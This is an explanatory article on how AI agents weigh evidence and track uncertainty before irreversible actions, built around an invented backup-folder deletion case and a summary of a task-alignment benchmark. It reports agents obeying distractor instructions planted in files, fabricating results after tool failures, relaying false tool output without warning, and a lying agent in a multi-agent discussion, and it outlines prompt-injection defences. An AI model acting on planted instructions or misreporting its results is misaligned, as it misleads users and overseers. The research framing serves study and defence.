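# Salience calibration and uncertainty tracking in AI agents that act on incomplete information

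## What an agent must weigh and estimate before it acts

An AI agent is software that completes a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, searching the web or filling in forms, and chooses each action partly based on the results of earlier ones. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Agents rarely have all the facts. Salience calibration concerns whether an agent bases its choices on the right information. Uncertainty tracking means estimating what is still unknown and updating that estimate as the task proceeds. Both matter most just before an irreversible action.

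### An invented example: the old backup folder

A small company's server has almost run out of disk space, and an engineer tells an agent to free some up. (The company and the server are invented.) The agent finds a folder called backup_old that takes up 210 gigabytes. Deleting it would solve the problem with one command, and there is no second copy. Is the folder still in use? The agent has three files to go on:

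- A log lists every occasion on which a program wrote to the folder. The last entry is fourteen months old.
- A notes file from a former employee contains the line "old backups, can go after the migration". Further down, it asks whoever reads it to convert the server's logs to a new date format.
- A configuration file for the accounts department's reporting program gives backup_old as the place where the program finds last year's invoices.

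The line in the configuration file is a *cue*, an input the agent needs to do the task correctly. The request about date formats is a *distractor*. It has no bearing on disk space, but an agent that tends to follow instructions may act on it anyway. The agent should give the log only a little weight, because it records writes but not reads. An unused folder and one that programs only read would both go fourteen months without an entry.

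An input's *relevance* is how much influence it should have, given the task and the evidence it carries, while its *salience* is how much influence it actually has. If the agent deletes the folder based on the log and the word "old", then the log had high salience and the configuration file had almost none, even if the agent read both. *Confidence* is the probability that an agent, or a method applied to it, assigns to being right or succeeding, such as 0.9 that nothing uses the folder. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations during one task.

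### What researchers call the problem

"Salience calibration" has no settled definition in the research literature. Here it means the match between salience and relevance across an agent's inputs. *Cognitively-Inspired Salience Computation for Intelligent Agents* (Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2019) defines salience as "the degree of influence that a factor has on a given decision", and this section uses the word in that sense. In psychology, salience usually describes whatever stands out, like a red dot among white ones. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, also lists an "objective" sense, in which a child's needs are salient even to a parent who pays no attention to them. That sense is close to what relevance means here.

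Work on salience tends to appear under other names, such as distraction, salience bias and task alignment. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses "salience bias" for cases where a striking but irrelevant detail crowds out an unstated requirement. In one example, a user who lives 50 metres from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there. Gemini and DeepSeek models recommended walking because the distance is short, and overlooked that the car has to get there too. Wu and colleagues then built 1,145 similar trick questions, and the best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. Failure rates on this set don't represent everyday use, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that had made a strong model fail. One model, GLM-5.1, recognised the trap but still went along with the request on 44% of the questions, and avoided the trap on only 27%.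 Salience concerns whether an input changes what the agent does, and an agent can read an input, and even comment on it, without acting any differently.

The term "task alignment" comes from *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that work through a command line. A task-aligned agent uses the information in its surroundings that the user's goal requires and ignores the rest. The paper defines cues and distractors much as we do above, and it places both in the same file because an agent that obeys every instruction would look capable if tested only on cues, and one that ignores every instruction would look robust if tested only on distractors. Salience calibration is a slightly wider idea because it also covers inputs like the backup log, which an agent should neither follow nor ignore.

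Agents can fail by misjudging the importance of information they have, as well as by lacking information. *PIVOT* (2026) traces wrong answers back through agents' reasoning to the earliest decision that could plausibly have gone otherwise. The most common failure it found was that the agent had the information and ignored it. Asking the agent what it relied on may not help much. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2025) examined which content 13 models kept when summarising texts at different lengths. The models had consistent priorities, but they could not report them by introspection, and these priorities matched human judgements of importance only weakly. Summarising a text is a different task from deciding whether to delete a folder, so this evidence is indirect, but it gives little reason to trust an agent's own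 account of which file influenced its decision.

### Doubt that a look-up can remove, and doubt that stays

The agent could resolve some of its doubt about backup_old by gathering more information. For example, the accounts department may have retired its reporting program last year and left the configuration file behind. The server's job schedule would show whether the program still runs. Statisticians call this *epistemic* uncertainty. It comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the noise or ambiguity that remains. The usual example, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) repeats, is a fair coin, where no amount of extra data lets a forecaster predict heads with more than 50% confidence. Similarly, the agent cannot learn from any file whether some other disk will fail next month and leave somebody needing the old backup.

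A confidence of 50% can thus describe two quite different situations. Suppose an agent knows that a coin is fair. Now suppose it knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and has no idea which. It should give 50% for heads in both cases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out the standard way to tell them apart, which measures uncertainty as entropy:

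total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each candidate explanation + disagreement between the explanations

The average uncertainty within each explanation is aleatoric, and the disagreement between explanations is epistemic. The fair coin and the trick coin each carry one bit of total uncertainty. The fair coin's uncertainty is all aleatoric, while the trick coin's is all epistemic and disappears after a single look at the coin. This calculation needs a set of candidate models that can disagree, but a deployed language model is just one model. Lin and colleagues point out that applying the formula to a single model classifies all uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from ignorance.

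Distinguishing a missing fact from an ambiguous request matters because the remedies differ. An agent that lacks a fact can look it up or hand the decision over. If the request is ambiguous, the agent can ask what it means. For example, "Free up some disk space" doesn't specify how much space to free or whether the agent may delete files or only compress them.

Lin and colleagues class that ambiguity as aleatoric, but one question to the engineer would clear it up, which makes it look epistemic. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is why the division breaks down for agents. Doubt that looks irreducible, given what an agent has read so far, becomes reducible as soon as the agent can ask a question or run a search, and irreducible again when it stops asking. They also show that specialists disagree about what the two terms mean. In a case like the trick coin,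 one school finds the greatest possible epistemic uncertainty because the two candidates contradict each other completely, while another finds almost none because only two candidates are left.

Kirchhof and colleagues prefer to put incomplete requests in a separate category, *underspecification*. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has different answers in different countries. They cite 2020 work by Min and colleagues, who found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. Training a model on more facts doesn't resolve these ambiguities, because the missing information is what the user meant. The objection seems right for agents, but the older distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is still useful if it is applied to a particular step and set of tools, by asking whether the agent could still do anything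 at that step to find out.

The agent has to ask that question repeatedly during a task. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most earlier research treats a model as receiving one prompt and giving one answer, with no new information in between. A flight-booking agent, by contrast, may start without knowing the traveller's dates, budget or feelings about layovers, and each reply or database query can reduce its uncertainty before it buys a ticket. That uncertainty should fall when the agent learns something useful and rise when it learns that an earlier assumption was wrong.

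### Tools, earlier mistakes and other agents

Agents also face sources of uncertainty that a model answering a single question doesn't. The most obvious is tools that return wrong results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) intercepted the results that 14 models received from a web search, a helper model and a program that runs code, and altered only the part that bore on the answer. When the alterations were believable, the agents carried the false content into their final answers 68.0% of the time for search, 40.1% for the helper model and 35.5% for code.

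Some of that is reasonable, because an agent searches when it lacks information and has to rely on something. So Yang and colleagues also looked only at items that the models had answered correctly without any tool. The false result still displaced the correct answer in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of these cases, which is harder to justify. All 14 models correctly answer without tools that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading doctored search results. As in the car-wash example, some reasoning traces show a model expressing doubt about the result and stating the correct value, then giving the user the false one without a warning.

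A tool can also break. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a sandbox with 8 tools, 9 types of fault and 30 multi-step tasks, each of which an agent could still complete by another route. Between 6% and 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication, meaning that the agent asserted a specific result it had never obtained. The error began when the agent first received the faulty data and didn't notice anything wrong. An agent could make the same mistake with the backup folder. It searches the server for any file that mentions backup_old, but it lacks permission to open the accounts department's directory, and the search comes back empty. That could mean that nothing uses the folder, or that a file that does is in the directory the agent couldn't search.

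Mistakes then carry over into later steps. In one run that *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) analyses, an agent got a wrong result at step 7, wrote code that relied on it at step 8 and returned the wrong answer at step 10. Steps 8 and 10 introduced no new errors. Similarly, an agent that guesses a folder is unused and writes "folder unused" in its notes can treat that guess as fact twenty steps later.

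Seeing its own earlier errors can also make a model more likely to make new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and had them keep a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first step. The study then rewrote the record of each model's previous answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors in the record, the worse the model did at turn 100, and larger models still showed the effect. Models that reason at length before answering did not, so the effect may matter less for today's agents. When one error makes another more likely, or errors share a cause, multiplying the confidences of a task's steps does not give the chance of finishing it.

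The last source is other agents. Suppose the agent asks two helpers whether backup_old is in use, and both answer no. If both read the same log, the agent has only one piece of evidence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "false consensus" for agents that come to agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. It gives two causes: the agents run on the same or similar models and so make the same errors, or they shift towards the views the others seem to hold.

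*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often pick the same wrong answer. In one extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so upgrading both helpers wouldn't make them better checks on each other. On drift, *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports that after an agent holding key evidence lied and left the discussion, honest agents could keep relaying the false evidence. It recommends keeping first-hand evidence separate from repetition, which for the two helpers means asking which files they opened.

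### Scoring an agent's confidence

An agent's estimates of its chances of success must be checked against what happened. *Calibration* means that things given probability *p* turn out true a fraction *p* of the time. *Overconfidence* means that the stated probabilities of success exceed the observed success rate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), coding agents reviewed finished attempts at programming tasks and put the chance of success at 61% to 77% on average, depending on the model, but the real success rates were 22% to 35%. *Discrimination* is the ability of confidence scores to rank successes above failures, and an agent can have it even if all its estimates are too high.

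A made-up record of 100 tasks shows how the usual scores work. The agent gives a confidence of 0.9 on 60 tasks and succeeds on 45 of them (75%). It gives 0.6 on the other 40 and succeeds on 20 (50%).

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate over groups of similar confidence, weighted by group size. The gaps here are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. With real data the confidences are spread out, so someone has to choose the group boundaries, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method ranks best.

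The *Brier score*, which doesn't require grouping, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. For a stated probability of 0.9, each success adds 0.01 and each failure adds 0.81. For 0.6, each success adds 0.16 and each failure adds 0.36. The total over the 100 tasks is 23, which gives a score of 0.23.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. The 65 successes and 35 failures form 2,275 pairs. The success has the higher score in 900 pairs, and 1,075 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) applies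 all three scores to whole trajectories, with one confidence and one outcome per task.

Now replace the agent's numbers with a constant. It succeeds on 65 tasks out of 100, so let it answer 0.65 every time.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on 60 tasks, 0.6 on 40 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 on all 100 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |

The constant is perfectly calibrated and also has the better (lower) Brier score. A formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating likely successes from unlikely ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. That last term is 0.2275 for both rows. For the constant, the penalty and the credit are both zero. The varying numbers get a credit of 0.015 for separating easier tasks from harder ones, but a penalty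 of 0.0175 for overconfidence, so their score is 0.0025 worse.

The constant doesn't help the engineer with the full disk, though. It gives 0.65 both for deleting backup_old and for deleting a folder of temporary files that nobody needs, so no action threshold (the probability of being right above which acting is better than the alternatives) could make the agent delete the temporary files but keep the invoices.

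## Setting how much each input should count and how sure the agent must be

We can't say the agent gave the configuration file too little weight without knowing how much weight it should have had. Probability theory has a rule for setting that weight, and decision theory has one for how sure the agent must be before it deletes anything. Both rules need numbers that real agents seldom have, so the figures below for backup_old, a hypothetical folder, are invented.

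### Likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the claim before the evidence (the prior odds) by this ratio. Bayes' rule is the usual standard for judging how a model revises its beliefs. For example, *BASIL* (2025) uses it to test for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users.

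Suppose the folder's name, age and log give the agent odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that nothing uses backup_old. The agent then reads the former employee's note, which amounts to "safe to delete". If such notes exist for half of the unused folders on the server and 5% of the used ones, the note has a ratio of 10. The agent next reads the configuration file that names the folder. Some old configuration files still name unused folders. If configuration files name 2% of the unused folders and 80% of the used ones, this file has a ratio of 1/40.

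4 × 10 × 1/40 = 1

The right odds are 1 to 1, or 50%.

If the employee also pasted the same sentence into a wiki page and an email, the agent could find all three copies, count them as independent, and never open the configuration file.

4 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 4,000

Odds of 4,000 to 1 are a probability of 99.975%. The agent should have given the second and third copies no weight, because someone who pastes a sentence three times does so whether or not it is true. Counting them inflated the odds by a factor of 100, and missing the file inflated them by a further factor of 40.

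This ratio measures an input's relevance. The request about date formats is equally likely to turn up whether or not anything uses the folder, so its ratio is 1 and it should not change the odds that anything does. Salience is the ratio implied by how the agent acts on an input. In the bad case, one sentence with a relevance of 10 had a salience of 1,000, and a file with a relevance of 1/40 had a salience of 1, as a distractor should.

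Some researchers prefer to add logarithms. In decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm), the prior odds are worth +6, the note +10 and the file −16, which sum to zero. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used decibans to measure how far 16 pieces of evidence moved models towards the truth. Qwen3 moved 4.4 decibans, multiplying the odds by 2.7, while Claude Opus 5 moved 1.4, multiplying them by about 1.4. The larger movement isn't necessarily better, since a model that overreacts to everything also moves a long way.

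How much a tool's report should count depends on how often the tool makes mistakes and which mistakes it makes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. Suppose the calculator is right 90% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over a hundred wrong numbers, its report favours 137 over 127 by 900 to 1. If half of its errors come from a fault that turns 127 into 137, the ratio is only 18 to 1.

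The same goes for the search that found nothing because the agent couldn't open the accounts department's directory. If that directory holds half of the files that might mention a used folder, an empty result has a ratio of 2. With full access and a 2% chance of overlooking a mention, the ratio would be 50.

Real models depart from Bayes' rule in several ways, one of which is that they discount their earlier conclusions. A Bayesian gives its earlier odds a weight of 1 when a new report arrives, but the nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic gave them weights between 0.20 and 0.65. The weight acts as an exponent, so a weight of 0.4 shrinks prior odds of 4 to 1 to 1.7 to 1 before the new report is counted. More capable models seem to follow the rule more closely overall. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran et al., 2025) found this pattern for both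 size and capability, but it covered only models without the later training that turns them into assistants.

Another departure is the one in the example. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) asked models to judge false claims about invented people, so the models had only the supplied news reports to go on. When three outlets carried the identical report instead of one, the share of false claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one wire story barely helped these two models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it. All three models are now old, and the first two are small.

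*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a forecasting agent could estimate the ratios itself. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the ratio produced inflated numbers that often had the wrong sign. It worked better to ask the model how typical the observation would be if the event were going to happen, ask again for the case where it wasn't, and compare the two scores.

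### Weighting measurements by their precision

When the inputs are measurements of the same quantity, the rule is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance, which is the average squared size of its error. Suppose the agent is estimating how many gigabytes of the server's disk fill up each day. A monitoring tool gives 10, with a variance of 1, and an estimate from last month's bills gives 20, with a variance of 9. The weights are 1 and 1/9, or 90% and 10% when scaled to add up to one.

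combined estimate = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11

variance = 1 / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9

The combined variance is slightly lower than the monitoring tool's own, so even the poor estimate helps a little.

An agent that treats both readings as having a variance of 1 will take the plain average, 15. It will also report a variance of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, when the true variance of that average is (1 + 9) / 4 = 2.5. So the agent gets a worse estimate and is more certain of it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, its 95% range, 13.6 to 16.4, would contain the true value only about 62% of the time. An agent's overconfidence may therefore come from a mistake in how it weighted its inputs, even if nothing is wrong with how it reports confidence.

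People seem to do this weighting fairly well without any arithmetic. According to *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs*, people who look at an object while handling it combine the two estimates of its size in a way that closely matches the formula, even though the reliability of each sense changes from moment to moment. Theories of perception call the inverse of variance *precision* and the weighting *precision weighting*. *Metacognitive Feelings* gives the example of a driver on a foggy night, whose brain relies less on sight and more on memory of how the road curves.

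### The probability above which to act

Is 50% enough to delete the folder? That depends on what a mistake costs. Let *B* be the benefit of deleting a folder that nothing uses and *L* the loss from deleting one that something does use, both compared with leaving it alone. If *p* is the probability that nothing uses the folder, deleting it is worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*

on average. This is positive when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *B*), which is the *action threshold*. With *B* = 1 and *L* = 99, it is 0.99. If the company did have a second copy, and a mistake cost only the trouble of restoring it (say *L* = 2), 0.67 would be enough.

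Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) derives the same formula for treatment. It traces part of the reasoning to Charles Peirce, who in 1884 worked out the average profit from predicting tornadoes.

A doctor can also order a test, and the agent can ask someone. Suppose the head of accounts always knows the answer, and interrupting her counts as a loss of 0.2. After asking, the agent deletes the folder only if nothing uses it, so asking is worth *pB* − 0.2. Asking is better than leaving the folder alone when *p* is above 0.2. It is better than deleting straight away when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − *p*) × 99, is more than 0.2, so when *p* is below 1 − 0.2/99, or about 0.998. The agent should therefore leave the folder alone when *p* is below 0.2,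 ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.998, and delete without asking when it is higher. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, set out the same three zones for medicine, as withholding treatment, testing, and treating without a test.

The possible ways of counting the evidence on backup_old now lead to these choices:

| What the agent counts | Odds that nothing uses the folder | Probability | Choice |
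|---|---|---|---|
| The note once, and the file | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | Ask |
| The note once, without the file | 40 to 1 | 0.976 | Ask |
| The note three times, and the file | 100 to 1 | 0.990 | Ask |
| The note three times, without the file | 4,000 to 1 | 0.99975 | Delete |

Either mistake alone would have been harmless because the agent would still have asked. With both, it calculates an expected gain of 0.975 and deletes the folder. At the correct odds, the expected value of deleting is 0.5 − 49.5 = −49.

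Miscalibration can do the same damage even when nobody can point to a misread file. Take an agent that gives a confidence of 0.999 for each of 100 folders, but is right about only 95 of them. By its own numbers, each deletion is worth 0.999 − 0.001 × 99 = 0.9. In fact each one is worth

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4

so the agent loses 400 over the 100 folders. If it had given 0.95, it would have asked every time and gained 75. Overconfidence at the top of the scale is therefore expensive, and also hard to rule out, since confirming a success rate above 0.998 takes well over a thousand cases.

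### What a question is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define the value of a question as how much better the agent can expect to do by choosing its best action after hearing the answer rather than now. The agent should ask if this outweighs the burden of asking. They object to the common practice of having an agent ask whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level, because a fixed level ignores the stakes. An agent making a diagnosis should need to be surer than one guessing an animal in a parlour game.

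Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to when to ask. The agent is most uncertain about the folder at 50%, where the answer from accounts is worth 0.5 before subtracting the penalty for asking. At 99%, when the agent is nearly sure, the same answer is worth 0.99. The value peaks there because 99% is the action threshold, where deleting and leaving the folder are exactly balanced and the answer settles the choice. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to agents that pick whichever question reduces uncertainty most, since that question may have nothing to do with the task. They also point out that asking first may not be worth it if the user can easily correct a wrong action afterwards, but a user can't easily undo the deletion of the only copy of last year's invoices.

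The agent should ask a question only if the answer could change what it does. Suppose the head of accounts is away and her colleague is right 95% of the time, whether or not the folder is in use. If the colleague says nothing uses the folder, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, which raises the agent's confidence that the folder is unused from 50% to 95%. That is still below the 99% threshold, so the agent would leave the folder alone whatever the colleague said and has no reason to ask. Under Böttcher and Felder's formulas for imperfect tests, asking this colleague is worthwhile only if the agent's initial confidence is between about 87% and 99.7%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains the general pattern for tuberculosis, where an imperfect test splits the doctor's single threshold into two, both of which depend on the test's likelihood ratios.

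The one exception is *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which counts a change in what the agent is authorized to do as a benefit of asking, along with changes in its beliefs and in the value of its actions. An engineer's "go ahead" can therefore be useful even if the engineer knows no more than the agent.

These calculations look only one question ahead, so they can undervalue asking. Suppose a second colleague is also right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent of the first colleague's. The agent could ask the first colleague, then ask the second only if the first says that nothing uses the folder. If both say so, the odds are 361 to 1, or 99.7%, which is enough to delete. Starting from 50%, this plan is worth only about 0.03 after a deduction for the questions, but asking the first colleague and then stopping is worth −0.2.

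The standard framework for planning several steps ahead is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a hidden state (whether anything uses the folder), a set of actions, the probabilities of what each action will change and reveal, and a reward for each outcome. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given everything it has seen so far. It picks the action with the highest expected total reward over current and later steps. Asking a colleague is also an action, but it changes the agent's belief and not the server.

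Nobody can run this calculation exactly for an agent that works in ordinary language. Lin and colleagues point out that classical methods assume the agent has a description of how the environment behaves and doesn't know only its current state. A language-model agent has no such description, and it may also be wrong about its own reasoning, which the classical theory normally leaves out. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues approximate the calculation by having a language model propose a few things the user might mean, score how well each fits the conversation, and simulate the answers to possible questions.

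### Where the standard strains

Nobody told the agent that *L* is 99. Böttcher and Felder can put a price on a mistaken treatment because health economists have estimated what people would pay for a year of life adjusted for its quality. A small company has no such estimates for lost invoices. At the correct odds of 1 to 1, asking beats deleting for any *L* above 0.4, so even a wildly wrong estimate of the loss would still lead to the right choice. The exact figure matters when the agent is nearly certain. At 4,000 to 1, an agent that put *L* at 999 instead of 99 would have asked, because its upper threshold would have been 0.9998. Overstating the loss from an irreversible action thus gives some protection against misjudged evidence, though it also leads to some unnecessary questions.

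A possibility missing from the agent's list is harder to deal with. The calculation assumes that if nothing uses the folder, deleting it does no harm. But the tax authorities may require the company to keep its invoices for several years, whether or not any program reads them. If there is a 2% chance of something like that, the probability that deletion is harmless can't exceed 0.98, however many programs the agent checks. The agent should then never delete without asking, and it should ask "may I delete this?" rather than "does anything use this?". Bayes' rule can't help, because it only moves probability between the possibilities the agent has listed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the same problem with users' intentions, which they say are too numerous to list.

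Evidence can also overlap without being an exact copy. Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that, once we know whether the claim is true, one piece of evidence gives no further information about another. Inverse-variance weights are likewise optimal only if the errors are uncorrelated, as *The Subjective Visual Vertical and the Subjective Haptic Vertical* states for the senses. Böttcher and Felder also assume independence, but acknowledge that real test results may be correlated. Manufacturers usually report each test's accuracy separately, so doctors often can't look up how much two tests overlap.

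If somebody does know the correlation, the correction is simple. For *k* measurements with equal variances, normally distributed errors and a correlation of *ρ* between any two of those errors, the set is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent measurements. Three are worth 3 if *ρ* is 0, about 1.9 if it is 0.3, and just 1 if they are copies. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out the corresponding values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time, and tested four models against them. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source should count as 1.702 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them a weight of 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol 1.702. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three outright copies as 2.914 reports instead of 1. GPT-6 Luna erred the other way and gave three partly dependent reports less weight than a single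 one deserves.

Shao and colleagues tested telling agents to count each source once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies, but it made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate when reports from the same source had independent errors, because the models discarded good evidence. The researchers also told the models how strongly the reports depended on one another. An agent that finds the same sentence in a wiki page, an email and a notes file would have to work out that dependence itself.

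## Testing whether an agent uses what is relevant and ignores the rest

We could compare salience with relevance for backup_old because we made up the numbers for both. With a real agent, a tester has to decide beforehand what ought to matter, put it where the agent will come across it, and see what the agent does.

The simplest test of this kind pairs a cue the agent should use with a distractor it should ignore, so an agent that obeys everything or ignores everything will fail. An agent that obeys everything uses 100% of the cues and resists 0% of the distractors, and one that ignores everything does the reverse. The tester should therefore multiply the two scores, which gives both agents zero, rather than average them, which gives both 50%.

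### How the Task Alignment Benchmark works

Mavali and colleagues took this approach in their Task Alignment Benchmark (TAB), released in May 2026. They started with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing test for agents that work through a command line. In one task the agent recovers a damaged database, and in another it repairs a project whose latest changes have gone missing. A program checks the machine's final state, so the agent can use any method that produces the right result.

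The researchers first removed details from the instructions, keeping the goal, until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer complete the task from the instructions alone. Six tasks never became that hard, so the analysis excludes them. Opus 4.7 still completed one of these with 95% of the text removed.

They then put the missing details back as a cue, somewhere the agent would find them while working. They chose the place by looking at which files three other agents had opened while solving the same task. The cue might be a comment in source code, a line in a data file, or a message that appears the first time the agent runs a common command such as *ls*. They put a distractor right beside the cue: a harmless request, such as saving a list of installed packages. Carrying out the request leaves a trace on the machine, so a program can check whether the agent did it.

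Good cues were hard to write. Four of the researchers independently reviewed every task, and 60 of the 89 tasks needed at least one revision. The reviewers objected most often to the cues, often because they didn't restore exactly what was missing from the instructions.

TAB has three scores:

- *Cue utilization* (*U*) is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task. It counts only runs in which the cue appeared in front of the agent, and only tasks that the agent can complete with the full instructions.
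- *Distraction resistance* (*R*) is the share of runs in which the agent leaves the distractor alone, out of the runs in which the distractor appeared.
- *Task alignment* is the product, *T* = *U* × *R*.

The conditions on *U* keep it from penalising an agent that lacks the skill for a task or never opened the file, but *U* doesn't prove that the agent used the cue. GPT-5.5 completes slightly more of the original tasks than Opus 4.7 does, so it might complete some tasks without a cue that Opus needed, which would inflate its score.

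### Capable agents that do too much

Mavali and colleagues ran ten models, three times per task. These are five of them, with all figures in percent:

| Model | Original tasks completed | *U* | *R* | *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

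The first three models differ by at most 10 points on cues but by up to 82 on distractors. Skill at the original tasks is a poor predictor of *T*. Qwen completes fewer than half as many of those tasks as GPT-5.5 but has a higher alignment score.

Agents that failed usually did the assigned task but also did something extra. In the database task, the cue is that a log file is corrupt and there are 11 records to recover, and the distractor is a request to write the operating system's kernel version to a new file. All three leading models used the cue. Opus 4.7 dismissed the distractor as "not from the user", GPT-5.5 treated it as another requirement, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called it a "secondary task" and did it first.

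The share of runs in which an agent both uses the cue and resists the distractor can be lower than *T*. It was 16% for GPT-5.5, whose *T* was 23%, and 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose *T* was 9%. The two figures would be about the same if using cues and resisting distractors were independent. Part of the gap may arise because *R* also covers tasks the agent can't complete. But the gap is also consistent with an agent that tends to do whatever it reads, and so obeys the distractor in the same runs in which it uses the cue.

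Distractors are much harder to resist when their wording ties them more closely to the task. Each distractor in TAB comes in three wordings that ask for the same thing. In the project-repair task, the first cites a general policy on recording software packages, the second mentions troubleshooting this web application, and the third says the record will help with restoring the missing changes. Across all tasks, MiniMax resisted 88% of distractors with the first kind of wording, 68% with the second and 50% with the third. The scores in the table are for the third kind, which is fairly hard to resist. Distractors were also more persuasive next to a useful cue. When the researchers removed the cue, the two models they tested obeyed the distractors 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

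Obeying may not always be wrong, since some of these requests look like house rules. A new employee who found a note saying that policy requires a package list before any work starts would probably make the list, and a manager might be annoyed if they didn't. TAB counts obeying such a request as a failure because it didn't come from the user. That is a reasonable default for an agent with permission to change things, but a company whose agents must follow written procedures would need a different standard. We also can't infer from a low *R* on harmless requests how often the same agent would obey a damaging one.

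All ten models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the evidence on newer models comes from narrower tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did well in the double-counting study, but its prompts described how the reports overlapped, whereas distractors aren't labeled. In a September 2026 study of unreliable tools, Yang and colleagues found that agents often made more tool calls after receiving a false result, as if something had seemed off, but still adopted the result at high rates. That test has no separate cue and distractor, so it can't replace a TAB score. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were equally new but differed by 67 points on *R*, so it would be unwise to guess a newer model's score from its release date.

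### Defences that remove the cue as well

Developers already have defences against *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent will read. A TAB distractor isn't an attack, but the same defences might stop an agent from obeying it. Mavali and colleagues tried six of them on three models. This table gives *T* for three of the six:

| Defence | GPT-5.4 mini | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen-3.6 35B |
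|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 33.3 | 37.3 |
| SIC (a language model cleans up what the agent reads) | 0.0 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| RUP (reminders of the user's instructions) | 51.1 | 41.5 | 37.3 |
| Task Shield (the model judges whether a text fits the task) | 52.5 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

Resistance to distractors is a poor target on its own, because a defense can score well on it while making the agent fail its task. On GPT-5.4 mini, SIC cut the share of runs in which the agent obeyed the distractor from 65% to 3%, but it also cut the share in which the agent completed the task from 36% to 1%, because the cleaning removed the cue along with the distractor.

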